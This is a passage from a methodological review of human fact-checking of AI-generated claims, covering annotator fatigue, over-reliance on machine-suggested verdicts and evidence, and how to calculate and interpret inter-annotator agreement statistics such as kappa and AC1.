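Suppose each annotator independently catches 90% of errors in the first block they see, 80% in the second and 60% in the third. If all three work in the order A, B, C, a majority vote catches 97% of the errors in block A but only 65% in block C. If they instead use the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, it catches 88% in every block. The chance that all three miss the same error in block C falls from 6.4% ($0.4^3$) to 0.8% ($0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.4$). This matters because nobody would recheck a claim that all three had accepted. Rotating the order may lower agreement, however, since annotators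 judge the same claim at different times and with different amounts of practice.

Shuffling individual claims would mix the order more thoroughly, but it would remove context that annotators sometimes need. For example, Chiang and Lee found biographies that merge several people with the same name. An annotator who saw the claims from such a biography scattered among claims from other responses would be unlikely to notice the mix-up. They would also have to find the right page again for each claim, and constant switching between contexts contributed to people's fatigue in Huang and colleagues' pilot.

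For most projects, it makes sense to keep the claims from each response together and shuffle the order of the responses. Projects could instead divide a long research report into sections. To separate the effect of a claim's position from the effect of the annotator's attention, researchers could have everyone read the full response first, then ask half of them to start labelling in the middle. Nobody seems to have tested this with claim checkers.

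Keeping each response's claims together leaves some room for anchoring. Thomas and colleagues suggest mixing search queries within a session so that consecutive items are clearly different, but they didn't test whether this helps. In claim checking, one label can also be a legitimate clue to the next. If a response has confused two people with the same name, the annotator has good reason to doubt its later claims, but not those in an unrelated response. When responses are in random order, a correlation between the last label of one and the first label of the next would therefore be a sign of anchoring.

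### Breaks, checkpoints and hidden tests

There is little evidence for limiting session length. Thomas and colleagues suggest capping the number of items per session or per day, but they didn't test this. The two-hour limit that annotators reported for political arguments is a reasonable starting point for other demanding work. Very short sessions have a drawback too, because each new session may introduce a new anchor and begin with a few slow, unsettled judgments. A project could start every session with a few practice claims that cover all the labels, and exclude them from the results.

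Software can reduce the effort annotators spend on tasks other than judging claims. Huang and colleagues' interface shows how many claims remain and lets annotators jump from a claim to its place in the report. Annotators can also return to an earlier checkpoint and resume later. The researchers say these features help prevent errors caused by fatigue, but they didn't compare the interface with a version without them.

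Researchers can detect fatigue, though not prevent it, by spreading hidden known-answer items evenly over the session. The items should be equally difficult in each part of the session, because a run of hard ones near the end would look like a loss of attention. Each part should also include both correct claims and errors. The *WarBias* application told annotators immediately whether they had spotted a planted error. This feedback may help them improve, but the results no longer show how people perform without it.

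A study needs roughly 200 judgments on claims with known answers from each half of a session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% in the first half to 80% in the second. An annotator who labels 120 claims, a quarter of them with known answers, provides only 30 such judgments across both halves. Researchers would have to combine results from about 13 such annotators, and they could still miss a serious decline in any one annotator.

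## Working from machine-made claims, evidence and verdicts

A language model can take over part of almost every step, which could shorten annotation sessions. It can draft the list of claims, find or summarise evidence, or propose a label for a person to confirm. But these drafts also anchor annotators' judgements, much as a rater's first label influences later ones.

The response about Anna Berg, the invented nurse, says that she closed her clinic because the city withdrew its grant. If a model drafts the list of claims and leaves out the causal one, annotators may never check it. If the model selects a passage from the city's archive as evidence, they will read that the city withdrew the grant but not why the clinic closed. And if it proposes the label Supported with a fluent explanation, they may not look further. Annotators can also make these mistakes when working from scratch, but they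 are more likely to make the same ones when they work from the same draft.

### Drafted claim lists

A machine-drafted list spares annotators from typing out claims and rewording each one to make sense on its own. How much time this saves is unclear, because studies that use drafts tend to give them to every annotator. Min and colleagues did so for FActScore, as did Lewis and colleagues for their dialogues.

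An editor working from a machine-drafted list of claims can spot a badly worded claim by reading the list, but must check the response to notice a missing one. The draft also gives the editor a starting point for how finely to split the text. Min and colleagues' annotators revised many of the drafted claims, but the study can't measure how much the draft influenced the final claims or the score because it had no comparison group that wrote claims from scratch.

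A small comparison group would be enough to find out whether starting from a machine-made draft changes the score. For each of 40 responses, for example, two randomly chosen annotators could edit the draft list of claims while two others write their own lists. Someone who doesn't know which lists the claims came from would then label them all. A difference in average precision between the edited and unaided lists would show that the draft had shifted the score. The researchers would still have to reread the responses to learn which lists were better, since a draft can also help annotators notice claims they would have missed.

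### Selected and summarised evidence

Help with evidence can save more time, because annotators otherwise have to search for pages and read them. In *Collecting Cost-Effective, High-Quality Truthfulness Assessments with LLM Summarized Evidence*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) compared full web pages with summaries. They recruited 200 American crowd annotators to judge 120 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on its six-level scale, from "pants on fire" to "true". Everyone saw a list of search results for each statement. In one group, clicking a result opened the full page, and in the other it opened a bulleted summary by a small 2024 Meta model.

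| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work for 600 judgments | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| Individual ratings that matched PolitiFact | 31% | 31% |
| Majority ratings that matched PolitiFact | 42% | 38% |

Annotators with summaries completed about 15% more judgments in the same time than those without. The "nearly double" in the paper's conclusion contradicts its own measurements. Annotators with summaries also agreed with one another significantly more, but no difference in accuracy was significant.

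The experiment is weaker evidence that summaries do no harm. With 600 judgments per group, it could easily have missed a true loss in accuracy of about five percentage points. Accuracy was also low in both groups, given that random guessing would match PolitiFact 17% of the time. The annotators were judging whether a statement was true overall, while claim checkers often need a source's exact wording. A summary might turn "the city withdrew its grant, and the clinic closed" into a statement that one event caused the other.

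Selected passages avoid this problem because they keep the original words. The most detailed test is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which crowd annotators checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI assistant had already searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers ran ten versions of the task, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the assistant's work. They focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

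Showing annotators the assistant's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, annotators who saw its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than those without help (64.0% against 61.5%). The evidence seems to have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it.

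In a later round, annotators from the same pool had gained experience and were considerably more accurate when working without help, and the selected evidence no longer made a significant difference. A long project may therefore benefit less from this kind of assistance than a short pilot would suggest.

Annotators who see only selected passages also depend on the search that found those passages. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 200 claims. For 18.5% of the claims, the paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed, and annotators were less accurate on those claims. A guideline could let annotators search further when the passages don't settle a claim, though this would use up some of the time saved.

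### Proposed verdicts

A proposed verdict saves the most time when people accept it quickly, but it also carries the greatest risk of over-reliance, which means accepting a suggestion that is wrong. Si and colleagues showed this with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They divided 80 crowd annotators into five groups and had each person judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Annotators took one minute per claim with the model's explanations, which included a verdict, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, but accuracy with explanations depended heavily on whether the model was right.

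| What annotators saw with the claim | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One argument for each side | 73% | 56% |

These figures imply that people are more accurate overall with explanations than with passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time, provided that they react to its mistakes in the same way. Current models should exceed 70% on many tasks. The errors left in the labels would then mostly be the model's own, which is a serious problem if the labels are meant to test that model or a similar one.

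A newer experiment shows how an average can hide missed errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened species. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked by a keyword search, and a third had an explanation written by one of OpenAI's open models.

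| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If $A$ is the share judged correctly, $B$ the share accepted and $w$ the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

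$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - B}{2w}$$

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given explanations caught only about half as many errors as the others. They accepted nearly every correct answer, which made up for most of the errors they missed.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of an honest assistant. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong, though it sometimes argued against the answer anyway. The result is closer to a worst case, in which the explanation usually defends wrong answers. Participants who saw the explanations didn't trust them more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did rate the AI that wrote the answers as more trustworthy.

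People sometimes use a model's wrong verdict even when they can easily check the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 crowd annotators, who saw a model's verdict on eight claims, with two evidence documents that they could open on the same screen. The annotators chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but every group saw a verdict, so the study can't show how people would have done without one.

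Jain and colleagues compared annotators who used an assistant with an unaided group. When the assistant showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning, annotators did better than the unaided group if the verdict was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. The assistant's full output, including a confidence score, lowered overall accuracy among the more practised annotators.

Time savings aren't guaranteed either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that, on subjective labelling tasks, people who reviewed a model's suggestions one by one took as long as people who labelled without them. Claim checking is less subjective, but an annotator still has to read the evidence to verify a suggestion. Much of the time saved in the other experiments may have come from annotators skipping that step.

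None of these experiments tested professional fact-checkers, who might be more sceptical or simply know where to look.

### Who accepts a wrong suggestion

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, examined when people correct a machine. In it, 2,784 crowd annotators checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", and the annotator marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the suggestions by hand so they could control where the errors were.

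They randomly varied three features of the task:

- whether annotators who rejected a figure had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of annotators would earn a bonus of £0.75

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. Having to enter the right figure made people miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for annotators' characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the order of good and bad suggestions made a meaningful difference.

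The gain in accuracy may come from reluctance to reject suggestions, so it doesn't show that extra work makes people more careful. For one table, only 21% of annotators recognised that the suggested figure was correct, because this required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Reluctance to reject suggestions improves the result on a table like that, but it would make the result worse on a set with more convincing errors.

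Many claim-checking protocols also require extra work for some labels. For example, Min and colleagues' annotators may have accepted some doubtful claims because rewriting a sentence felt like more effort than clicking a supporting one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another make the corrections, so that every answer takes the judge the same effort.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. Of the participants, 1,230 had completed a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, although sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain them. Annotators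 who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views. Beck and colleagues therefore recommend using a varied group of annotators, and they warn that AI researchers may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves.

The kind of error mattered too. Annotators caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules to recognise. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so timing wouldn't have revealed which errors they missed. In claim checking, a wrong year is the equivalent of a misspelt number, while the unsupported "because" in the Berg example resembles the harder kind of error.

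Beck and colleagues could not include a group that saw no suggestions, so their experiment shows what makes people more or less likely to correct a suggestion, but not whether the suggestions helped or harmed them overall.

### When agreement rises but accuracy doesn't

In Roitero and colleagues' experiment, summaries raised agreement between annotators but not their accuracy. A short summary may be easier to interpret consistently, or it may omit the same details for everyone, so people make the same mistakes. We can't tell which explanation is right from agreement alone, because two annotators who follow the same wrong suggestion also agree.

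Suppose two annotators label 100 claims as Supported or Not-supported. Without help, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that is also right 80% of the time then proposes a label for each claim. Each annotator accepts 95% of the model's correct labels and 75% of its wrong ones.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 81% |
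| Claims on which the two agree | 68 | 85 |
| Claims on which they agree but are wrong | 4 | 11 |
| Share of an annotator's labels that match the model's | 68% | 91% |

Agreement rises by 17 points while accuracy barely changes. Shared mistakes increase from 4 claims to 11, and a project that reviews only disagreements would miss all of them.

The last row matters when researchers use the labels to score models. The model that made the suggestions would appear to be 91% accurate, although its true accuracy is 80%. Another model that is also 80% accurate, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score 69% on the same labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports this kind of inflation in practice. A GPT model's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who had worked unaided.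 For a Llama model, the difference was 0.35.

Researchers can avoid favouring one model by taking suggestions from a system they don't plan to test. This works less well if both systems make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same search engine.

### Designs that limit the pull

Annotators can label a claim first and see the machine's suggestion afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this order reduced over-reliance. It loses most of the time savings a machine verdict could offer, but the project keeps an independent first label for every claim, and researchers can see what the suggestions changed. For example, if the suggestions led an annotator to fix 12 mistakes but abandon 5 correct labels, the net gain is 7 correct labels. This calculation requires some claims with known answers.

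The DeepMind experiment most directly supports a related option, which is to show people the model's evidence but never its verdict. Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work between the model and people. They accepted the model's verdict when it was confident, and had people label the remaining sentences after seeing its evidence but not its verdict. With the majority human label used for those sentences, this method was 91.3% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. It leaves the model's confident mistakes unchecked, so a project that needs independent labels should also have people label a random sample of the confident cases.

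Showing the best argument on each side stops one explanation from dominating. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing verdicts, which neither helped nor harmed them measurably. A language model can easily write a convincing case for a false claim, and annotators then have to judge the arguments as well as the evidence.

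Hiding the model's identity might weaken the effect of people's attitudes to AI, but none of these experiments tested this. Annotators may also guess from other cues. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the evidence sources, some participants tried to judge a document's reliability from its format, language and use of statistics, and some gave more credit to documents that contained numbers. Annotators could similarly trust an explanation because it is fluent. The interface can at least avoid revealing that a suggestion came from a well-known model or from the one that wrote the response.

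Requiring annotators to quote a passage makes it harder for them to accept the model's verdict without reading anything. They should choose the passage themselves, because accepting one the model has highlighted takes no more effort than accepting its verdict. Every label should also require similar work, given what Beck and colleagues found about required corrections. An annotator who chooses NotEnoughInfo has nothing to quote, but could list the pages they read and name the missing detail.

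Planting wrong suggestions measures how often people accept them, but may not make people more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start did not improve accuracy, although nobody told the annotators that the suggestions were wrong. The measurement also needs a fair number of planted errors. If an annotator accepts 10 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. The planted errors should be as hard to spot as the model's real ones, because a test made up of wrong dates would be a poor measure of how often the annotator accepts false causal claims.

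## Measuring agreement between annotators

Annotators who follow the same guideline will not always give a claim the same label, so a model's score depends partly on who did the checking. To find out how much, researchers have two or more annotators independently label part of the data, called the overlap sample, and count how often their labels match. For the labels to be independent, the annotators must not confer or see the same machine suggestion. Agreement shows only that the labels are repeatable, since annotators can agree on a label that is wrong.

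### Five ways to calculate agreement

Raw agreement is the share of claims that both annotators labeled the same way. It is easy to understand, but some matches would occur even if nobody read the claims. Two people who each mark 90% of claims Supported at random would match on 82% ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

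$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of claims that the first and second annotators labeled $k$. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given their label shares, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators, corrected for chance. It averages raw agreement over all pairs of annotators, so a claim on which two out of three agree scores one third, because only one of the three pairs agrees. It calculates chance agreement from all the annotators' pooled labels.

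Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among labels for the same claim, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were paired at random. Alpha still works when some annotators skipped some claims. It can also treat some disagreements as less serious than others, which is useful for a scale with a middle label such as partial support.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

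$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1} \sum_k \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

where $q$ is the number of possible labels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of claims that received label $k$. The reasoning is that annotators guess on only some claims, and that they are probably guessing less if nearly all their labels are the same. With two labels, this estimate is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split and falls towards 0 as one label becomes dominant. Kappa's estimate also starts at 0.5 but rises towards 1.

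### The same raw agreement with different labels

The two estimates can lead to very different results. In both cases below, two annotators label 100 claims and agree on 90.

| | Even labels | Mostly Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Supported | 45 | 88 |
| Both say Unsupported | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first says Supported | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says Supported | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
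| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the second case, each annotator marks 93 claims Supported. Kappa's chance agreement is $0.93^2 + 0.07^2 = 0.870$, so kappa is $(0.900 - 0.870)/(1 - 0.870) = 0.23$. AC1's chance agreement is $2 \times 0.93 \times 0.07 = 0.130$, so AC1 is $(0.900 - 0.130)/(1 - 0.130) = 0.89$. Krippendorff's alpha is close to kappa in both cases, at 0.80 in the first and 0.24 in the second.

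Raw agreement is the probability that two annotators gave the same label to a randomly chosen claim. Kappa measures how well one annotator's label predicts the other's. In the second case, the second annotator chose Unsupported for 2 of the 7 claims the first labelled Unsupported (28.6%) and for 5 of the 93 the first labelled Supported (5.4%). The difference, 23.2 percentage points, equals kappa here because both annotators labelled 7 claims Unsupported. When those totals differ, the two measures generally don't match exactly. These annotators agree on most claims but seldom on which ones are unsupported.

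AC1 removes the agreement expected from guessing and measures how much of the remaining possible agreement annotators reach. It assumes that annotators with lopsided labels seldom guess, which can inflate the score. Two people who each mark 93% of claims Supported at random would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.85.

Kappa can understate the reliability of careful annotators. Suppose two people are each right about 95% of claims and make independent mistakes. If half the claims are unsupported, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are, it is 0.45, although their accuracy and raw agreement haven't changed. Kappa will therefore tend to fall as models make fewer errors, even if annotators are just as accurate.

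Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the annotators in the second case had agreed on four unsupported claims instead of two, and on 86 supported claims, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.39, while AC1 would stay at about 0.88.

Kappa may be unusable with very small samples. Jung and colleagues had two medical students judge ten machine-written questions on qualities such as clarity, and reported AC1 because it handles skewed labels better than kappa does. If both students had approved all ten questions, kappa would have been undefined, because its formula would give zero divided by zero. If one had rejected a single question and the other none, kappa would have been 0 and AC1 0.89. Neither figure would be a good measure of reliability with only ten questions and almost no rejections.

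It is best to publish both raw and chance-corrected agreement, along with the number of claims that received each pair of labels. Readers can calculate any of these statistics from the counts, but one statistic isn't enough to recover the counts. For example, a kappa of 0.77 corresponds to raw agreement of about 88% if the labels are evenly split, and about 96% if 90% of them are Supported.

The counts also show whether one annotator is stricter. In the second case, the disagreements are evenly split, so both annotators would report a precision of 93%. If the first annotator had been more lenient in all ten disagreements, their precision figures would be 98% and 88%. Raw agreement would still be 90%, AC1 and Fleiss' kappa would not change, and Cohen's kappa would rise slightly, to 0.26. For a project that reports model scores, this ten-point difference in precision may matter more than any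 of the agreement statistics.

### Published agreement figures

Several studies, most of them using biographies, have measured agreement on claims from AI answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three annotators check 786 claims to test an automatic checker against the majority label. The three annotators could use the whole internet, unlike those for FActScore.

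| Study | Annotators and evidence | Overlap sample | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, 2023 | Two fact-checkers who searched Wikipedia | 10% of the data, or about 18 biographies per model | 96%, 90% and 88% for three models | – |
| Chiang and Lee, 2024 | Two fact-checkers given the Wikipedia pages of people who share a name | 10 biographies per model, with about 21 claims each | 74.4%, 85.3% and 84.2% for three models | – |
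| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Three people with full internet access | 786 claims | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.77 |
| Amatya and colleagues, October 2026 | Two of the researchers, given search results and Wikipedia passages | 173 to 266 claims, depending on the question | 78% to 84% | Cohen's kappa 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Niwa and colleagues, October 2026 | Two new annotators, given the deciding passage and compared with the final label | 50 claims | 94% (all three labels match) | – |

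Min and colleagues' label counts allow a rough estimate of kappa. If the overlap sample had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, kappa would be about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. The models differ more in kappa than in raw agreement because 71% of PerplexityAI's labels were Supported, which makes chance matches more likely. PerplexityAI's biographies also contained copied opinions and material about the wrong people, which may have made them harder to label.

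Other people who label FActScore claims may agree less often than these figures suggest. Two graduate students who relabelled 200 of the claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* matched on only 73%. Agreement depends on the annotators, their instructions and the evidence as well as on the claims.

Amatya and colleagues' audit reports both raw agreement and kappa for three questions about the same set of claims.

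| Question | Claims | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the search results support the claim? | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| Is the claim relevant to the prompt? | 266 | 84.2% | 0.54 |
| Do the Wikipedia passages support the claim? | 173 | 82.1% | 0.64 |

Relevance has the highest raw agreement, but Wikipedia support has the highest kappa because its chance agreement is lower. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives chance agreement as $(p_o - \kappa)/(1 - \kappa)$, which is 0.66 for relevance and 0.50 for Wikipedia support. The annotators must have called about three quarters of the claims relevant, so they would often have agreed by chance. Relevance would have a much higher AC1 than Wikipedia support, at roughly 0.76 against 0.65.

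The lower kappas in this audit probably have more to do with the choice of claims than with searching or skewed labels. Amatya and colleagues drew equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and human annotators considered many of the rejections wrong. Such a sample contains more borderline claims than ordinary responses do, so the researchers caution that its agreement rate does not apply to all claims. Different searches did not lower agreement, because both annotators read the same results and could not look for more. Skewed labels don't explain the kappa of 0.50 for search results either, because chance agreement on that question was only 0.56.

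How a study treats unsettled claims also affects its agreement figures. The audit's annotators could answer "Cannot tell from evidence", which the researchers then counted as unsupported. Merging two labels never lowers raw agreement, because it can turn a disagreement into a match but not the reverse. Studies that keep three labels, such as FActScore, are therefore at a slight disadvantage when raw figures are compared.

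Niwa and colleagues' 94% comes from a much easier task than the original annotation. The original annotators had to find a deciding passage among as many as ten web pages, while the two relabellers received the claim with the passage already chosen. The test shows that people usually draw the same conclusion from a given passage, but not whether they would have found that passage, noticed a contradiction elsewhere or stopped reading at the same point. The original annotators also recorded no passage for claims labelled NotEnoughInfo, so either the sample left those claims out or the missing passage may have revealed the label.

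With only 50 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. But agreement among three sets of labels is a stricter test than agreement between two. If two of the three sets matched on the claims where all three did not, the average agreement between pairs would be 96%.

Niwa and colleagues give no agreement figure for their three original annotators, who did all the searching through pages. Their merging rules settled 98% of accuracy labels, but that figure doesn't measure agreement because it includes claims on which the annotators disagreed.

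Jung and colleagues' study of health questions shows that agreement can fall when annotators have more to read. To measure precision, two experts labeled claims in an AI's conclusion as supported, contradicted or neither, based on a full systematic review (a long survey of medical studies). They agreed on 69% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.52 and an AC1 of 0.55. To measure recall, they checked whether the AI's conclusion contained each claim from the review's own short conclusion, and they agreed on 83%, with a kappa of 0.66 and an AC1 of 0.67. The recall task had one fewer label, which makes raw agreement easier, but kappa was also higher. Kappa and AC1 are close in both tasks because the labels were fairly evenly spread.

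Agreement between experts is a more realistic target for automatic checkers than 100%. Jung and colleagues' automatic judge, which ran on a small OpenAI model, matched one expert's precision labels on 71% of claims and the other's on 68%, about as often as the experts matched each other.

### Why annotators disagree

The table below gives all the causes of disagreement that Min and colleagues found. Its last column lists changes that might prevent each kind.

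| Cause | Share | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing interpretations | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", but he produced only one music video | A rule on how much work justifies a job title |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Boseman "became an African American pioneer" | Removing opinions before labelling, or giving them their own label |
| Annotation mistake | 21% | An annotator missed a fact in a table on another page | Training and a second check |
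| Inference | 16% | Jack Leach "has since become" a member of England's Test team, but the source doesn't make clear since when | A rule on what annotators may infer |
| Strictness | 11% | A building was Edmonton's first with the LEED environmental certificate, but Wikipedia says the first to reach LEED Gold | A rule on loose wording |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 5% | Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2009 or 2008, depending on where one looks | A rule on which version takes priority |
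| Two people confused | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso | A claim that identifies the person |

Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to claims that are inherently debatable, a category that covers interpretation, subjectivity, inference and strictness. A guideline can settle many of these by choosing one answer. Inference and strictness are the easiest, because the annotators have usually read the same words and need only a common standard. Differing interpretations are harder, because a rule about the job title "producer" won't help with the next ambiguous title. A separate label for opinions solves only part of the problem, because annotators may disagree about what counts as an opinion.

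Annotators in the study agreed on an average of 91% of claims. Rules that settled every disagreement about inference and strictness would raise agreement to about 93%. Settling differing interpretations and subjective claims as well would raise it to about 97%. Most of the remaining disagreements would come from mistakes, and better rules can't prevent mistakes such as overlooking a table.

These shares are rough. The published percentages match 19 disagreements divided into groups of 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, although a larger sample with the same proportions would also match. If there were 19, the true share of annotation mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 43%. The examples also come from PerplexityAI's biographies, whose copied opinions may have made subjective claims more common than in the other models' biographies.

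A rule can also make all annotators agree on a wrong label, so before adding a rule, it helps to check whether the resulting label would satisfy a reader of the response.

A team can sort disputes by cause during annotation. If most are oversights, the project needs better checking rather than a longer guideline, but if most are about inference, one extra rule may settle dozens of claims.

### Whether one annotator would give the same label twice

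All the figures so far compare different people. A project can also compare an annotator with themselves by having them label some of the same claims again later. The same statistics apply if the project treats the earlier and later labels as coming from two annotators.

This helps to explain disagreement between people. Suppose annotator A would call a certain claim Supported with probability $p_A$, and annotator B with probability $p_B$. With two labels, the probability that they disagree is

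$$\underbrace{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}_{\text{wavering}} + \underbrace{(p_A - p_B)^2}_{\text{different standards}}$$

The first part of the disagreement is the average rate at which the two annotators would change their own labels if they saw the same claims again. If A and B disagree on 15% of claims and each changes 5% of their own labels, then about 10 points of their disagreement come from lasting differences in how they apply the rules, and discussing those differences could help. If each changed 14% of their own labels, discussing their standards would achieve little. The claims may be too vague, or the annotators too rushed, for either of them to label consistently.

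Having annotators label some claims more than once would also make changes in agreement over time easier to interpret. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement among three student annotators of Setswana tweets fell over seven batches. Comparing the students' labels with each other can't show whether the students drifted apart or each became less consistent.

The direction of the changes also matters. If an annotator changes ten labels, five in each direction, they are probably wavering on close cases. If nine of the ten change from Supported to Unsupported, they have probably become stricter, because random changes would be that lopsided only about 2% of the time. The project team may then need to recheck claims the annotator accepted early on.

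A fair test of an annotator's consistency needs a long enough gap that they don't remember their first answer. The repeated claims should be unmarked and mixed with new ones. The annotator should also see a saved copy of the original evidence, because otherwise an edit to a Wikipedia page could look like a change of mind. A hundred repeated claims are enough for a rough estimate. If 95 labels stay the same, the true rate of self-agreement is probably between 89% and 98%.

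Checking labels against the written rules is less work. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, this check of the first annotator's labels found missing labels and labels that contradicted a rule, and the annotator corrected those they agreed were wrong. The check catches lapses, but not inconsistency on claims where the rules allow either answer. The published agreement figures use the corrected labels, so they may be slightly higher than figures for the original labels would have been.

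### Why claims from one response are not independent

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that each claim provides separate information. Claims from the same response often don't, because annotators read the same pages and make some decisions that affect several claims at once.

Some labels depend directly on others. In Min and colleagues' example of Ylona Garcia, an annotator who had found evidence that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* would also have changed the label of the claim that it is a TV show. If only one of two annotators found that evidence, they would disagree on both claims.

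An annotator's decision about who a biography describes can affect how they label every claim in it. Chiang and Lee's annotators agreed on how many people each biography seemed to be about in 90%, 90% and 100% of biographies for the three models. With ten biographies per model, 90% means one disagreement. If two annotators checked a single-person biography of 21 claims against different pages, they might disagree on most of those claims, which alone could lower agreement on a model's claims by up to ten points. That is nearly the whole gap between the lowest and highest figures in the study, so the gap is weak evidence that one model's claims were harder to label.

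Zhao and colleagues used their automatic checker to mark each claim in biographies written by GPT-4o as right or wrong. Errors in neighbouring claims were only weakly correlated (about 0.1), and errors in claims further apart showed no significant correlation. When the researchers put a false statement in the first sentence, precision in the second fell by just half a point, and the rest of the text was no less accurate.

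This doesn't make the claims independent. The calculation compares each claim with the average for its own response, so it leaves out differences between responses, which can be large. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Thirty claims about one obscure person are mostly evidence of how the model handles that person, and much weaker evidence of how it handles everyone else.

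Suppose two annotators label the same 20 responses, each containing 30 claims, and agree on 540 of the 600 claims. Agreement is 90%, and treating the claims as independent gives a confidence interval of about 88% to 92%. But suppose they disagreed on two claims in each of 18 responses and on 12 claims in each of the other two. An interval based on variation between the 20 responses then runs from about 85% to 95%. It is about twice as wide because a new sample might easily contain no difficult responses or four of them.

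The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate such an interval. A program draws 20 responses at random from the 20 in the sample, allowing repeats, and calculates agreement on all the claims in them. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The program must draw whole responses, because drawing individual claims would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow again. The same method works for kappa, AC1 and a model's precision.

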